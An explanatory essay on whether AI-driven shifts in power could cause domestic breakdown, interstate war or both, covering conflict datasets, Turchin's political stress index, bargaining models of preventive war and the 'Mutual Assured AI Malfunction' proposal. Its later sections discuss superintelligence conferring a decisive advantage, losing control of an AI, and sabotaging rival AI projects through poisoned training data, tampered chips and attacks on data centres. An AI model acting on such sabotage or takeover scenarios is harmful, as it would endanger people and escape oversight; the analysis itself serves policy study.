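# How AI-driven shifts in power affect domestic stability and interstate conflict

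## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) may change the balance of power among states, as well as who earns, pays tax and governs within them. Writers have mostly treated these two effects separately. *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) observed that public debate had focused more on jobs, inequality and human extinction than on geopolitics. A literature on geopolitics has since developed, but it gives less attention to effects within states. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, generally uses "stability" to mean the absence of conflict between states. Its editors acknowledge in a footnote that AI could also disrupt economies and institutions without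 causing such conflict.

The question is whether an AI-driven shift in power could cause the collapse of order within states, war between them, both at once, or neither.

In an invented example, Borland is the strongest state in the world, and its rival Aven has an economy four-fifths as large. Aven's firms and armed forces adopt AI quickly and its economy grows by 8 per cent a year, while Borland's grows by 2 per cent. Aven overtakes Borland in the fourth year and is about 40 per cent larger after ten. In both countries, companies need fewer clerks, programmers and accountants. Aven's government relies mainly on taxes on wages, so its revenue grows more slowly than the economy. Borland's revenue does worse because its companies rent their AI from Aven, so much of the profit from replacing workers goes abroad. Borland's generals may want to fight before the gap widens. Aven's laid-off clerks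 may strike, riot or do little. Either government might fall, and the rivalry might be a major cause or play no part.

### Power shifts, transitions and AGI

A power shift is a change in the relative economic or military strength of two or more states. Aven's growth produces one from the first year, even though Borland is growing too. A power transition is a shift in which a rising state reaches or passes the strongest one, as Aven does in year four. A shift can go on for decades without becoming a transition, so findings about transitions do not necessarily apply to other shifts, such as a middling state falling behind its neighbour.

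A transitional order is the period in which old rules and rankings among states no longer hold and new ones are not yet settled. It may begin well before one state overtakes another. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd describe the present roughly this way. They see the postwar consensus eroding and open great-power competition returning as AI advances, but they do not say AI is the cause. This overlap will make it hard to judge AI's role in later events, since a war in such a period might have happened without AI.

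Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, but definitions differ in how much they require. RAND's newsletter *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) defines it as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Mitre and Predd require human-level or better cognition across a wide variety of tasks. Kreps and colleagues let the contributors to their collection define the term themselves, and report that most definitions combine human-level performance on valuable tasks, general scope and some degree of autonomy. A system that programmed and planned better than every human expert but failed at a few things children can do could meet the looser definitions but not RAND's. Two forecasters who expect the same systems can therefore give different dates for AGI.

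None of these definitions covers whether the AI is being used. AGI does little for a country's output or its army until firms, ministries and soldiers work with it. The spread of a technology from its inventors into general use is called diffusion. A power shift doesn't require AGI, either. Aven could get its 8 per cent from ordinary AI that is widely adopted.

### How researchers count wars

Testing a claim about war requires a rule for what counts as one. The usual rule for wars between states comes from the Correlates of War Project and is set out in Sarkees's *The COW Typology of War*. It defines an interstate war as sustained combat between the regular armed forces of states, with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths among all of them within twelve months. The combat must be mutual, so a massacre of prisoners does not count as a war. A state counts as a participant if it suffers 100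 deaths or puts 1,000 troops into active combat. The death total includes soldiers who die of their wounds or of disease in the war zone, but excludes civilians.

The death tolls are estimates, and governments have reasons to understate or overstate them. When a source gives only a combined figure for killed and wounded, the project's coders assume three wounded for every one killed. The project lists only 95 interstate wars from 1816 to 2007, and *A Revised Look at Interstate Wars, 1816–2007* concludes that more than 30 per cent of them need a correction to at least one basic entry: whether there was a war, who took part, who started it or how it ended. Statistical claims about rising powers and war rest on this small and partly disputed set of cases.

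The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold. It records an armed conflict when fighting over government or territory, with a state on at least one side, kills at least 25 people in a calendar year, and calls it a war when the deaths reach 1,000. It also counts civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment. A border campaign that killed 700 soldiers and 400 townspeople would therefore be a war under UCDP's definition but fall below the Correlates of War threshold.

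Uppsala University's *UCDP* press release on 2025 lists eight conflicts between states, up from two in 2023 and the most since records began in 1946. These were not necessarily all wars, since thirteen of all 65 conflicts that involved a state reached that level.

Some datasets even include disputes in which nobody died, as Our World in Data points out. A death threshold may work poorly for an AI rivalry. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers attacks on a rival's AGI programme by hacking, sabotage or assassination, many of which could stay covert. Such a campaign could be very hostile yet cause fewer than 25 deaths.

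### Unrest and domestic breakdown

Unrest means strikes, protests, riots and scattered political violence that leave the state in control. Domestic breakdown means the state loses its ability to govern, through civil war, revolution or collapse. Even a general strike that forces out a prime minister is unrest if the ministries keep working, the police still take orders and taxes still come in.

Conflict researchers make a similar distinction. Svensson, Schaftenaar and Allansson (2022), in *Violent Political Protest*, created a separate category for protest in which informally organised civilians challenge a state and there are at least 25 casualties in a year. The announcement of their dataset, Uppsala University's *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (2022), reports that such protest has become more common around the world and often occurs alongside armed conflicts involving states,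 but cautions against viewing the protest as an escalation of those conflicts. Violence also does not necessarily mean that a political system has failed. *Political violence in democracies* (2025) describes electoral, ethnic, criminal and terrorist violence inside democracies, which scholars have tended to overlook because democracies have less of it than autocracies.

Suppose AI put millions of people out of work and ten years of riots followed, but the government stayed in power throughout. A researcher who counted riots as breakdown would report that a prediction of collapse had come true.

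The Political Instability Task Force, a US government project, has the closest thing to a working measure of domestic breakdown. Under its codebook, *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2017), a conflict is an internal war only if each side mobilises at least 1,000 people and the fighting causes at least 1,000 deaths overall, with more than 100 in at least one year. A state also fails, even without a war, when its government cannot effectively govern at least half of its population and territory. Coders grade the failure of authority from 1 to 4, and the top two grades come closest to domestic breakdown. Grade 3 means that authority has failed in a substantial part of the country or around the capital, and grade 4 means that it has collapsed altogether.

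The fit is imperfect because deaths measure violence, and a state can keep control despite violence or lose it with little violence. The codebook lists the Chinese student movement of 1989 among the mass movements it treats under revolutionary war, although the state crushed the movement and kept control. Most of the mass movements that brought down Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 and 1990 do not qualify as revolutionary wars, because neither side used much violence.

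The task force also counts events in which the government never loses control. A country enters its list of "adverse regime changes" if it drops six points or more within three years on a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). A country could qualify if an elected president abolished elections while every ministry went on working. The list has 131 such changes for 1955 to 2016, and Marshall and colleagues estimate that about a third involved a complete or nearly complete collapse of central authority. Counting the whole list as breakdown would therefore roughly triple the number of collapses. The distinction matters here because some writers expect AI to help governments turn authoritarian, and a firm dictatorship is close to the opposite of a state that cannot govern.

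State fragility is how likely a state is to break down under strain. It is a level of risk, so a state can be fragile for years without breaking down. Marshall (2008), in *Fragility, Instability, and the Failure of States*, describes the task force's attempt to forecast instability two years ahead and puts the accuracy of its recent models at 80 to 90 per cent. Marshall was a member of the task force, and its forecasts cover instability in the broad sense, which includes regime changes. The concept of fragility is still useful because the same loss of jobs might bring down a fragile state but cause only a few bad years in a sturdy one.

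### Four causal links

Four separate causal claims lie between "AI advances" and "states collapse and go to war".

- AI shifts power between states. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint without peer review, argues that states generate power from their population, economy and political capacity, and that AI acts on all of these. Laird (2026), in *AI and International Security*, reports a similar argument from the AI company OpenAI, whose team interviewed former US defence secretaries and other senior officials: AI will matter more through the foundations of national power than through autonomous weapons or cyber operations. Arguments and interviews make the claim plausible. Measuring how far power has in fact moved is a separate job.

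- A power shift leads to war. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) appeals to a tradition, going back to the Greek historian Thucydides, that treats uneven growth as a cause of war, and adds uncertainty about the balance of power and fear of being overtaken. One proposed mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them will later be strong enough to break it. The shift may not even have to be real. Mueller's point is that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so a mistaken belief could also start a war.

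- AI causes domestic breakdown. This claim has steps of its own. In the version about work, AI has to take away jobs or tax revenue, the loss has to produce unrest, and the unrest has to overwhelm the state. Employment figures bear on the first step only. AI might also work the other way, by giving governments better means of watching and policing the people who would overthrow them.

- Breakdown and war cause each other. A civil war may draw in neighbours, and a lost war may bring down the government that lost it; these are different processes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) observes that research on war and advanced AI has dealt almost entirely with the great powers. One of its hypotheses is that smaller conflicts, civil and proxy wars among them, make a great-power war more likely. That covers only the path from the smaller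 conflict to the larger.

The way researchers count wars complicates the last of these claims. The Correlates of War Project places each war in only one category at a time. When a foreign army joins a civil war, the project keeps the war on its civil list and notes the intervention. If there is a large enough change in who does most of the killing to alter the war's type, the project records the end of one war and the start of another. A search for civil and interstate wars that occur together can therefore miss a single war that was both.

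Evidence for one link often does duty for the whole sequence. The arithmetic is against this. A sequence can never be more probable than its least probable step, and it is less probable unless all the other steps are certain. With invented figures:

1. AI causes a large power shift: 50 per cent.
2. Such a shift, once it has happened, leads to war (20 per cent), so shift and war: 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent.
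3. Such a war, once it has begun, breaks down one of the states (30 per cent), so all three: 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 per cent.

The least likely step has a 20 per cent chance of happening, and the whole sequence has a 3 per cent chance. Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Estimating the chances of war and breakdown separately and multiplying them would give the wrong answer if one AI shock made both more likely. The 3 per cent also covers only one route to both outcomes. Breakdown might come before war, or a war might start over something unconnected with AI, and each additional route adds to the total chance of both.

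### Four views

Four views of the question differ over which of these links hold.

- AI upsets the order between states and the order inside them at once, so war and domestic breakdown come together and feed each other.
- The main danger is war, because a state that expects to fall behind quickly has a reason to fight while it still can.
- A great-power war remains unlikely, because a lead in AI does not remove a rival's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, and because economies and armies take up new technology slowly.
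- AI makes governments harder to overthrow, a possibility that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises for non-democratic regimes in particular.

Only the view that expects a joint crisis depends on all four links. The view that puts war first depends on AI shifting power and that shift leading to war, and it could be right even if every state involved remained stable at home. Those who trust in deterrence reject the link from power shift to war, at least between nuclear powers, and slow adoption gives them a reason to expect a smaller shift. They may still worry about domestic stability. James Fearon, who defends deterrence in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, worries that AGI could help people subvert social cohesion on a mass scale. The view that AI entrenches governments is incompatible with the link from AI to domestic breakdown, but not with war. Two regimes that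 nobody at home could remove might still fight each other, so this view and the one that puts war first could both be true.

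## The view that war and domestic breakdown would come together

Three theories could explain why war and domestic breakdown would come at the same time. All three are older than modern AI, and they disagree about where the trouble starts.

### Theories of combined crisis

The sociologist Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979) compares the French, Russian and Chinese revolutions, and argues that each began when the old regime needed more money and soldiers to keep up with stronger foreign rivals. The regime could not raise them, because its farm economy was too backward or because politically powerful landowners blocked reform. In her account, the army and administration then broke down, peasants revolted, and revolutionaries took over a state that had already largely collapsed.

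Jack Goldstone, also a sociologist, gave more weight to strains inside the country. His *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) covers the English Civil War, the French Revolution, the Ottoman crisis of the seventeenth century and the fall of China's Ming dynasty. He argued that as populations grew, governments ran short of money, members of the elite competed for too few positions, and ordinary people became poorer. A state could usually survive one of these strains, but not all three at once.

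*Chaos and Governance in the Modern World System* (1999), by Giovanni Arrighi and Beverly Silver, comes closest to describing war and domestic breakdown as a joint crisis. It compares two changes of world leadership, from the Dutch to the British and from the British to the Americans. Both times, they argue, rivalry between states and social conflict within them grew worse as the old leader lost its ability to keep order. They expected the next change to differ. Military power had stayed with the United States while financial power was moving to East Asia, and they thought this split made war between the strongest states less likely, though a long period of disorder remained possible.

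These theories support different claims. Skocpol argues that the threat of war helps cause domestic breakdown. Goldstone's three strains can bring down a state even if it has no dangerous rival. Only Arrighi and Silver trace domestic and interstate conflict to the same change, and they rely on two past cases.

### Turchin's political stress index

Goldstone also proposed a way to measure the pressure on a state. The biologist and complexity theorist Peter Turchin revised it, and Turchin (2013), in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability*, defines a political stress index, Ψ, as the product of three components:

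Ψ = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

- Mass mobilisation potential is (1/w) × the share of the population living in cities × the share aged 20 to 29. Here w is the relative wage, which is workers' pay divided by GDP per head. Pay can rise while w falls, if the economy grows faster than pay does.
- Elite mobilisation potential is (1/ε) × the number of people in the elite per government job. Here ε is average elite income divided by GDP per head, so the component rises when the elite has less to share out or fewer posts to fill.
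- State fiscal distress is national debt as a share of GDP × a measure of public distrust in the state.

Multiplying the three components reflects Goldstone's idea that the strains are most dangerous in combination. If all three double, the index rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2), whereas an average of the three would only double. A 50% increase in each more than triples the index. But if a government halves its fiscal distress while mass hardship doubles, the index does not change.

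Turchin assumes this form rather than deriving it from data. He also drops the constants that would set the index's level, because he is interested only in how it changes over time. An eightfold rise therefore does not mean that civil war has become eight times as likely, and there is no known value at which a state breaks down.

The components also influence one another, so a fall in relative wages (w) can raise the mass component at once and the elite component years later. When w falls, a larger part of national income goes to the top, and more people become rich enough to enter the elite. The elite does well at first, but then its numbers outgrow the extra income, average shares shrink, and competition for office gets worse. Some of the losers become what Turchin calls counter-elites, people who turned radical after failing to get a place at the top.

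*The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) notes that the index leaves out influences from abroad, such as a powerful neighbour that foments insurrection or a jump in world food prices. Foreign rivalry can enter only indirectly, for example if military spending adds to the debt. This is a large gap for anyone who wants to use the index to predict a joint crisis, because even a perfect forecasting record would support only the claim about domestic breakdown.

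### The 2010 forecast

In January 2010 the journal *Nature* asked experts where their fields would be in ten years. Turchin forecast growing instability in the United States and western Europe. He noted that American instability had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, so another peak could be due around 2020. That year brought the Covid-19 pandemic and mass protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Journalists recalled the forecast in several admiring articles, including TIME's *This Researcher Predicted 2020 Would Be Mayhem*.

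Turchin and Korotayev finished the more careful assessment in January 2020, using data up to 2018, so it does not depend on the events of that year. They counted anti-government demonstrations (peaceful gatherings of at least 100 people) and riots (violent clashes involving more than 100). In the United States, both became roughly ten times as frequent after 2010. Britain, France, Italy and Spain had similar rises. Before 2010 the numbers had been low or falling, so Turchin could not have made his forecast by extending the recent trend.

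However, the increase was in unrest, and none of the five countries broke down. The two researchers left out revolutions, purges and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to analyse. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations outnumbered riots by five to one after 2010. Turchin was also evaluating his own forecast.

The sociologist William Davies thinks Turchin was lucky. In *Peter Turchin’s empty prophecies* (2023), he points out that the United States was already under strain in 2010 from the financial crisis and political polarisation. It is also unclear which theory the forecast tested. The *Nature* piece cited a 50-year cycle, while Turchin and Korotayev attribute the forecast to the stress index, which leaves that cycle out. Turchin did not publish the details of the American index until 2013.

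Georgescu, an economist at the European Central Bank, used American data to test the theory behind the index in *The structural-demographic theory revisited* (2023). The data supported none of the three predictions tested: that a surplus of workers lowers relative wages, that the surplus then enlarges the elite until elite incomes fall, and that an overcrowded elite produces instability. Automation explained more of the variation in wages than any other factor, and elite incomes kept rising as relative wages fell.

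A review of the field, *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, found 35 works mainly about this theory. Only two of them, Georgescu's paper and Turchin and Korotayev's, set out to test it. Most of the rest apply the theory or discuss it. *Squeezed from the top* (Muñoz-Rodríguez, Ferrero and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses it to explain the upheaval in Chile in 2019. The result favours the theory, but the analysis was done after the event. The evidence so far is one success, judged in part by the forecaster himself, and one failure.

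### How AI could produce a combined crisis

The AI version of this view has four steps: rivalry raises government spending, automation cuts wages and the tax revenue from them, displaced graduates add to the discontented elite, and a divided state becomes a target or takes risks abroad. Nobody seems to have published all four as a single argument. Different writers argue for different steps, and most of the connections between the steps are inferences from the older theories.

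The argument about rivalry appears in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of Scale AI. They expect states to compete for AI chips because AI turns capital into labour, so a country's power comes to depend on how many chips it has. They recommend subsidising chip factories at home, although these cost more, and report that China invests the equivalent of the CHIPS Act, the American chip subsidy programme, every year. They treat this spending as necessary to stay competitive and do not ask whether it could overstretch a state's finances, a worry that comes from Skocpol and Goldstone.

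Hendrycks and colleagues are more alarmed about wages. They argue that the Industrial Revolution caused considerable disruption even though it took decades, and that AI could replace workers in many occupations much faster. Retraining might be too slow, and existing welfare systems were designed for temporary unemployment or trouble in a single industry. If AI still cannot do some important tasks, people with the scarce skills needed for them may capture most of the income. Otherwise, most of it may go to the owners of data centres.

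*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models how such losses could spread through the economy. In its "displacement spiral", AI replaces workers and their lost income weakens demand. New tasks that create work for people can slow or stop the spiral. The paper is a stress test, like those that regulators run on banks, and its author says it is not a prediction. It also treats the depth of any crisis as something policy can change.

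Turchin's equations give a rough idea of how a fall in the demand for labour would affect the stress index. In his model, fitted to American wages since about 1930, a 10 per cent fall in the demand for labour relative to supply lowers real wages by about 16 per cent, with a lag of around five years. Suppose that AI causes such a fall in Borland, the invented country that is losing its lead, and also makes GDP per head 10 per cent higher than it would have been. The growth makes up some of the loss, but real wages are still 11 per cent lower and the relative wage 19 per cent lower. Mass mobilisation potential rises by about 24 per cent.

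This is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether relationships from the twentieth century will hold for AI. Georgescu's findings count against Turchin's claim that a surplus of workers drove wages down. But if automation lowered wages instead, a faster kind of automation could lower them again.

The loss of tax revenue is a further inference, and it depends on how a country taxes. Suppose that wages make up 60 per cent of Borland's national income and profits 40 per cent, and that the government taxes wages at 30 per cent and profits at 15 per cent. Its revenue is 24 per cent of national income. If the wage share falls to 45 per cent, revenue drops to just under 22 per cent. If the economy also grew by 10 per cent, the government would collect nearly as much as before, so automation need not reduce revenue in a fast-growing economy. The danger is greater for a country like Borland,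 where much of the profit goes to a foreign supplier of AI.

AI can do office work, including work done by graduates. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026), of the Czech Academy of Sciences, observes that the workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the displaced workers of the past. He imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose income depends on the technology, in conflict with a movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it. This conflict could begin before the job losses. Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life caused by the expectation that a technological threshold is near, so the break could come before the threshold is reached. The public's view of who was to blame for a round of layoffs would matter more than whether AI had really caused them.

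Jedlička does not use the stress index, and displaced graduates are hard to fit into it. In Turchin's equations, elites multiply because low wages make some people rich. An accountant who loses her job raises the elite component only if the researcher already counts her as elite, because her loss of income then lowers the elite average. A government that replaced civil servants with AI would raise the component more directly, by leaving fewer posts to compete for.

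Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, a fierce critique of the theory, accepts part of this step. It rejects the idea that frustrated graduates explain recent American politics, since only about 5 per cent of recent graduates were out of work around 2024 and the typical graduate household earned far more than the average one. But it agrees with the political scientist Samuel Huntington that a severe shortage of suitable jobs has destabilised other countries. In 1960, South Korea's law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. If AI pushed a rich country towards a similar shortage, the essay's objection would be much weaker.

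Suppose that the elite component in Borland rises by 30 per cent. Debt goes from 80 to 100 per cent of GDP, partly to pay for the rivalry with Aven, and the share of people who distrust the government goes from 60 to 72 per cent. Together with the fall in relative wages, these changes make the index about 2.4 times as high, although no component has risen by more than half.

AI might deepen political divisions for reasons unrelated to jobs. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who can use AI to change public opinion cheaply, and finds that a single ruling elite benefits from polarising the public. When two elites compete, polarisation can rise or fall, and an elite that already has a majority may prefer consensus. The model leaves out the harms of polarisation, such as political violence.

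A rival may then see the divided state as an easy target. Or the divided state's leaders may take risks abroad, to rally support or because they expect to be weaker later. Political scientists have long debated both ideas, with mixed results. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that fear of a rival's sudden rise could tempt a state to act first, and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But they discuss automation in a separate chapter and never suggest that a government in trouble at home would be more likely to attack.

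Two works come closer to linking domestic breakdown with war. Jedlička expects that AI could lead to conflict both within and between states, though he does not argue that one would trigger the other. *AI World Order* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, argues that AI intensifies competition between the United States and China while eroding the sovereignty of states. It describes crises of "agency, responsibility, and truth" rather than civil war.

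The best reason to expect both crises at once is the strain on the government's budget. An AI rivalry would require more spending on chips and weapons just as displaced workers needed more support, and a falling wage share would reduce the revenue available for both. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a tax on AI services to distribute the gains. But the tax would fall on the firms the country needed to keep up with its rival, and their owners could use their wealth and influence to resist it, much as landowners did in Skocpol's account. The government might then have to choose between falling behind its rival and losing control of the country.

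Whether war and domestic breakdown came together would depend in large part on growth. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a future in which AI makes countries so rich that their leaders see more to gain from trade than from rivalry. A rich government could afford both chips and welfare. Some countries would also cope better than others. Jedlička thinks the European Union's welfare systems and the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy might each soften the shock. One rival might therefore break down while the other remained stable, and the stable one might have no need to fight.

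### Whether the theories fit only known crises

Goldstone drew his theory from some of the crises that he then used to test it. Turchin and Korotayev admit that this made the first tests partly circular. They reply that researchers have since applied the theory to new cases, and they list about twenty detailed studies, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. This answers the charge of circularity fairly well, but nearly all the cases are crises. To know how often high stress leads to breakdown, researchers would need to look just as closely at states that came under similar stress and survived. The list includes at least one such state, Britain at the time of the Chartists, a mass movement for the vote that never brought down the state.

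The theory's long waves of instability last two or three centuries, and the United States has been through only about one and a half of them. Turchin concedes this in *Why theory is important responding to two reviews by Scott Alexander*, a reply to the blogger, but argues that it doesn't matter much because he developed the theory on other societies before applying it to America. That is a reasonable defence of the long waves, but the 50-year cycle is harder to defend. It predicts an American peak around 1820 that did not occur, which Turchin and Korotayev attribute to favourable conditions at the time. They may be right, but if good conditions can cancel a peak, a missing peak does little to test the theory.

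In *Linking “Micro” to “Macro” Models of State Breakdown*, the theorists Turchin, Gavrilets and Goldstone acknowledge three unsolved problems in forecasting: how to tell that a stable-looking state has become unstable, whether protests will fade or grow into revolution, and which groups will lead a radical movement. The second problem also applies to the AI argument, because even if every economic step went as described, the result could be ten years of strikes rather than revolution.

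### How long a transition lasts

The word "transition" can describe almost any period. Arrighi's earlier book, *The Long Twentieth Century* (1994), treated Wall Street's growing power since the 1970s as a sign of American decline but, as Davies notes, made no concrete prediction. If the transition began in the 1970s and continues today, it includes every war and riot of the past fifty years. Persuasion makes the same criticism of Turchin's eras of American instability, which run from the 1850s to the 1910s and from the 1970s to the present. These eras cover roughly two-thirds of the years since 1850, so a crisis in a randomly chosen year would probably fall in one of them.

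Turchin and Korotayev reply that their waves have no fixed length, and that forecasters should measure the pressures on a state instead of counting the years since its last crisis. This is an improvement, because debt and wages are measurable. But without a threshold above which breakdown becomes likely, a supporter can still call any rise in the index a warning and, if no breakdown follows, say that the trigger hasn't come yet.

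A firmer answer would define the terms in advance. For Aven and Borland, the transition could begin when Aven's economy reaches nine-tenths the size of Borland's and end ten years after it overtakes. The prediction would be that during this period the two fight a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least one of their governments loses control of a substantial part of its country. If only one of these happened, the prediction would fail. The combined-crisis view has no list of such tests yet, but *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* offers something similar for the economic step. It lists eleven hypotheses to monitor, including whether AI lowers prices and whether new tasks appear for workers, and four conditions that would together justify a lower estimate of the danger.

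## The view that a fast power shift makes war the main danger

A state that expects a rival to overtake it quickly may fight while it can still win, even if both countries are calm and solvent at home. The theory behind this view comes from political scientists who study war as a failure of bargaining.

### Why states fight when they could bargain

War destroys things, so two states should both do better by settling their dispute without fighting. Suppose that Aven and Borland dispute something worth 1. Borland would have a 70 per cent chance of winning a war over it, and the war would do damage worth 0.1 to each side. Borland can then expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting, and Aven can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Any split that gives Borland between 0.6 and 0.8 leaves both better off than war.

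In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that under very broad conditions there are bargains both sides would prefer to war. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides failed to reach one. The lack of a world government to stop them from fighting isn't enough to explain this, and neither is one side's expectation of gain. Fearon thought two explanations held up well. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, so that each misjudges what the other would accept. Or they may face a commitment problem, because one of them would later have a reason to break the deal.

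He traced preventive war to the commitment problem rather than to unequal growth itself. A rising state doesn't want a war while it is weak, so it has good reason to offer concessions. But it would have to keep making them after it became strong, and no court could force it to do so.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause fighting in several seemingly different situations. These include preventive war, surprise attacks by states that gain from striking first, and disputes over something that would make its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. In each case, both sides prefer some bargain to war but cannot commit themselves to keeping it. Powell found the same mechanism in models of coups and long civil wars, so a fast shift of power between groups inside a country could also cause fighting.

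### The condition for preventive war

A simple inequality gives a sufficient condition for a declining state to attack:

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ + c′)

The left side is the value of war now, and the right side is the most that peace could be worth.

- p is the declining state's chance of winning a war now, and c is what the war would cost it.
- d is the weight it puts on the future, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − d for the present. Even if the rising state gives up everything in dispute for now, that is worth only 1 − d.
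- p′ is the declining state's chance of winning later, after the shift, and c′ is what a later war would cost the rising state. By then the rising state can expect 1 − p′ − c′ from fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining state can get at most p′ + c′.

Let Borland be the declining state, with p = 0.7, both costs at 0.1 and d = 0.9. War now is worth 0.6 to Borland. If its chance of winning later falls to 0.3, peace is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.46. Aven cannot credibly offer enough to prevent war, so Borland attacks. If the chance falls only to 0.5, peace is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.64, so a bargain exists. With these figures, Borland attacks if its later chance of winning is below about 0.46.

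Aven never plans to attack in this example. Borland fights to avoid the bad peace terms it would have to accept later. Aven's peaceful intentions therefore do little to reassure Borland unless Aven also intends to offer generous terms.

The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary, so war may still come when the condition fails. The figure of 0.64 holds only if Borland gets the best possible terms after the shift. Aven might instead offer only as much as Borland could expect from a later war, which is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. Peace would then be worth at most 0.46 to Borland again, and Borland would attack.

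Speed matters because a slow shift gives the rising state more time to make concessions. If Aven's rise takes so long that Borland puts a weight of 0.4 on the period before it, d is only 0.6. Peace can be worth 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 to Borland, even though its chance of winning still ends at 0.3. The cost of war matters at least as much. With the original fast shift, doubling both sides' costs to 0.2 lowers the value of war to 0.5 and raises the limit on peace to 0.55, so the condition for war no longer holds. In a nuclear war the cost could exceed anything the winner gained, which is why Fearon and others expect deterrence to survive AI.

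A declining state may have reason to fight even if it is already the weaker one. A state with only a 40 per cent chance of winning now might still fight if it expected to have almost no chance later. This matters for AI because the country that stands to gain most from it may already be the strongest.

Powell also describes a reason to fight that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterring a rival costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war to remove the threat would be cheaper. An endless race to buy chips and weapons could create this incentive even if neither side pulled ahead.

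### How AI could make a bargain harder

The main reason to expect an unusually large and fast shift in power is that AI can speed up the research that produces better AI. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI running at once, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. They call fully automated research of this kind an "intelligence recursion". Even if it sped up progress only tenfold, a country could get ten years of AI development in one. A small lead might grow into a very large one before a rival could catch up or the two could negotiate.

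The rival may also find it hard to tell how far ahead the leader is. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite images show roughly how large a data centre is, but not which algorithms it runs. The problem will get worse if developers keep their best models inside the company for longer. Spies would help, but even the developers may not know exactly what their models can do, because, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues, tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A secret cyberattack could add to the confusion, because a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already disabled some of its systems.

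Secrecy is mainly relevant to Fearon's other explanation for war, in which the two sides misjudge each other's strength. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a particularly awkward case, in which a state believes it has a technological advantage but cannot demonstrate it on a small scale, because its rival would learn from the demonstration and respond. The state would then struggle to get concessions that matched its real strength.

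More openness would help with this problem but might not prevent war. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted. Delaney likewise warns that a country might become more alarmed after learning what its rival's AI could do.

The largest commitment problem would come from a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that its owner could get its way against everyone else and keep doing so. The most commonly suggested source is superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. If Aven gained such a lead, Borland's later chance of winning would fall to about zero. Aven could also fight at no cost, so it would have no reason left to compromise. With p′ and c′ both at zero, peace is worth at most 0.1 to Borland, which would choose war even if war cost it 0.5 instead of 0.1.

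States keep many promises because they expect to deal with each other again and because a state that is cheated can retaliate. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* argues that these incentives disappear if one state gets far enough ahead. Delaney adds that a rival's superintelligence need not be unacceptable in itself, since a country that could guarantee to share the wealth from it and never use it for conquest would be offering something much better than nuclear war. The difficulty is making that guarantee credible when the country could break it without facing retaliation.

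People disagree about whether such a lead is possible. Delaney thinks a country that developed superintelligence alone would more likely than not gain one. A reader who had investigated the question put the chance below 10 per cent, because even a superintelligence would struggle to disable a rival's nuclear forces reliably. Another reader expected AI to look like an ordinary commercial product, with military uses arriving too gradually to alarm rivals. The argument for war requires only that leaders fear Delaney might be right about the technology.

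### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think that rivals could stop a bid for superintelligence without a war. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A country that races to superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it succeeds or loses control of the AI. Its rivals will therefore sabotage the project, and because every country knows this, none should start. Borland can use sabotage to keep its chance of winning a later war from collapsing, so it no longer needs to fight now.

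The proposal has a ladder of responses:

- espionage, to find out what a rival is building
- covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers tamper with training data, chips or the AI itself, much as the Stuxnet virus damaged Iran's nuclear programme
- open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant
- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities, including threats against targets unrelated to AI

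Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a country could not protect a project from all of these threats. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars, yet spies and hackers could still get in. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the leading powers, and they think physical attacks are probably unnecessary.

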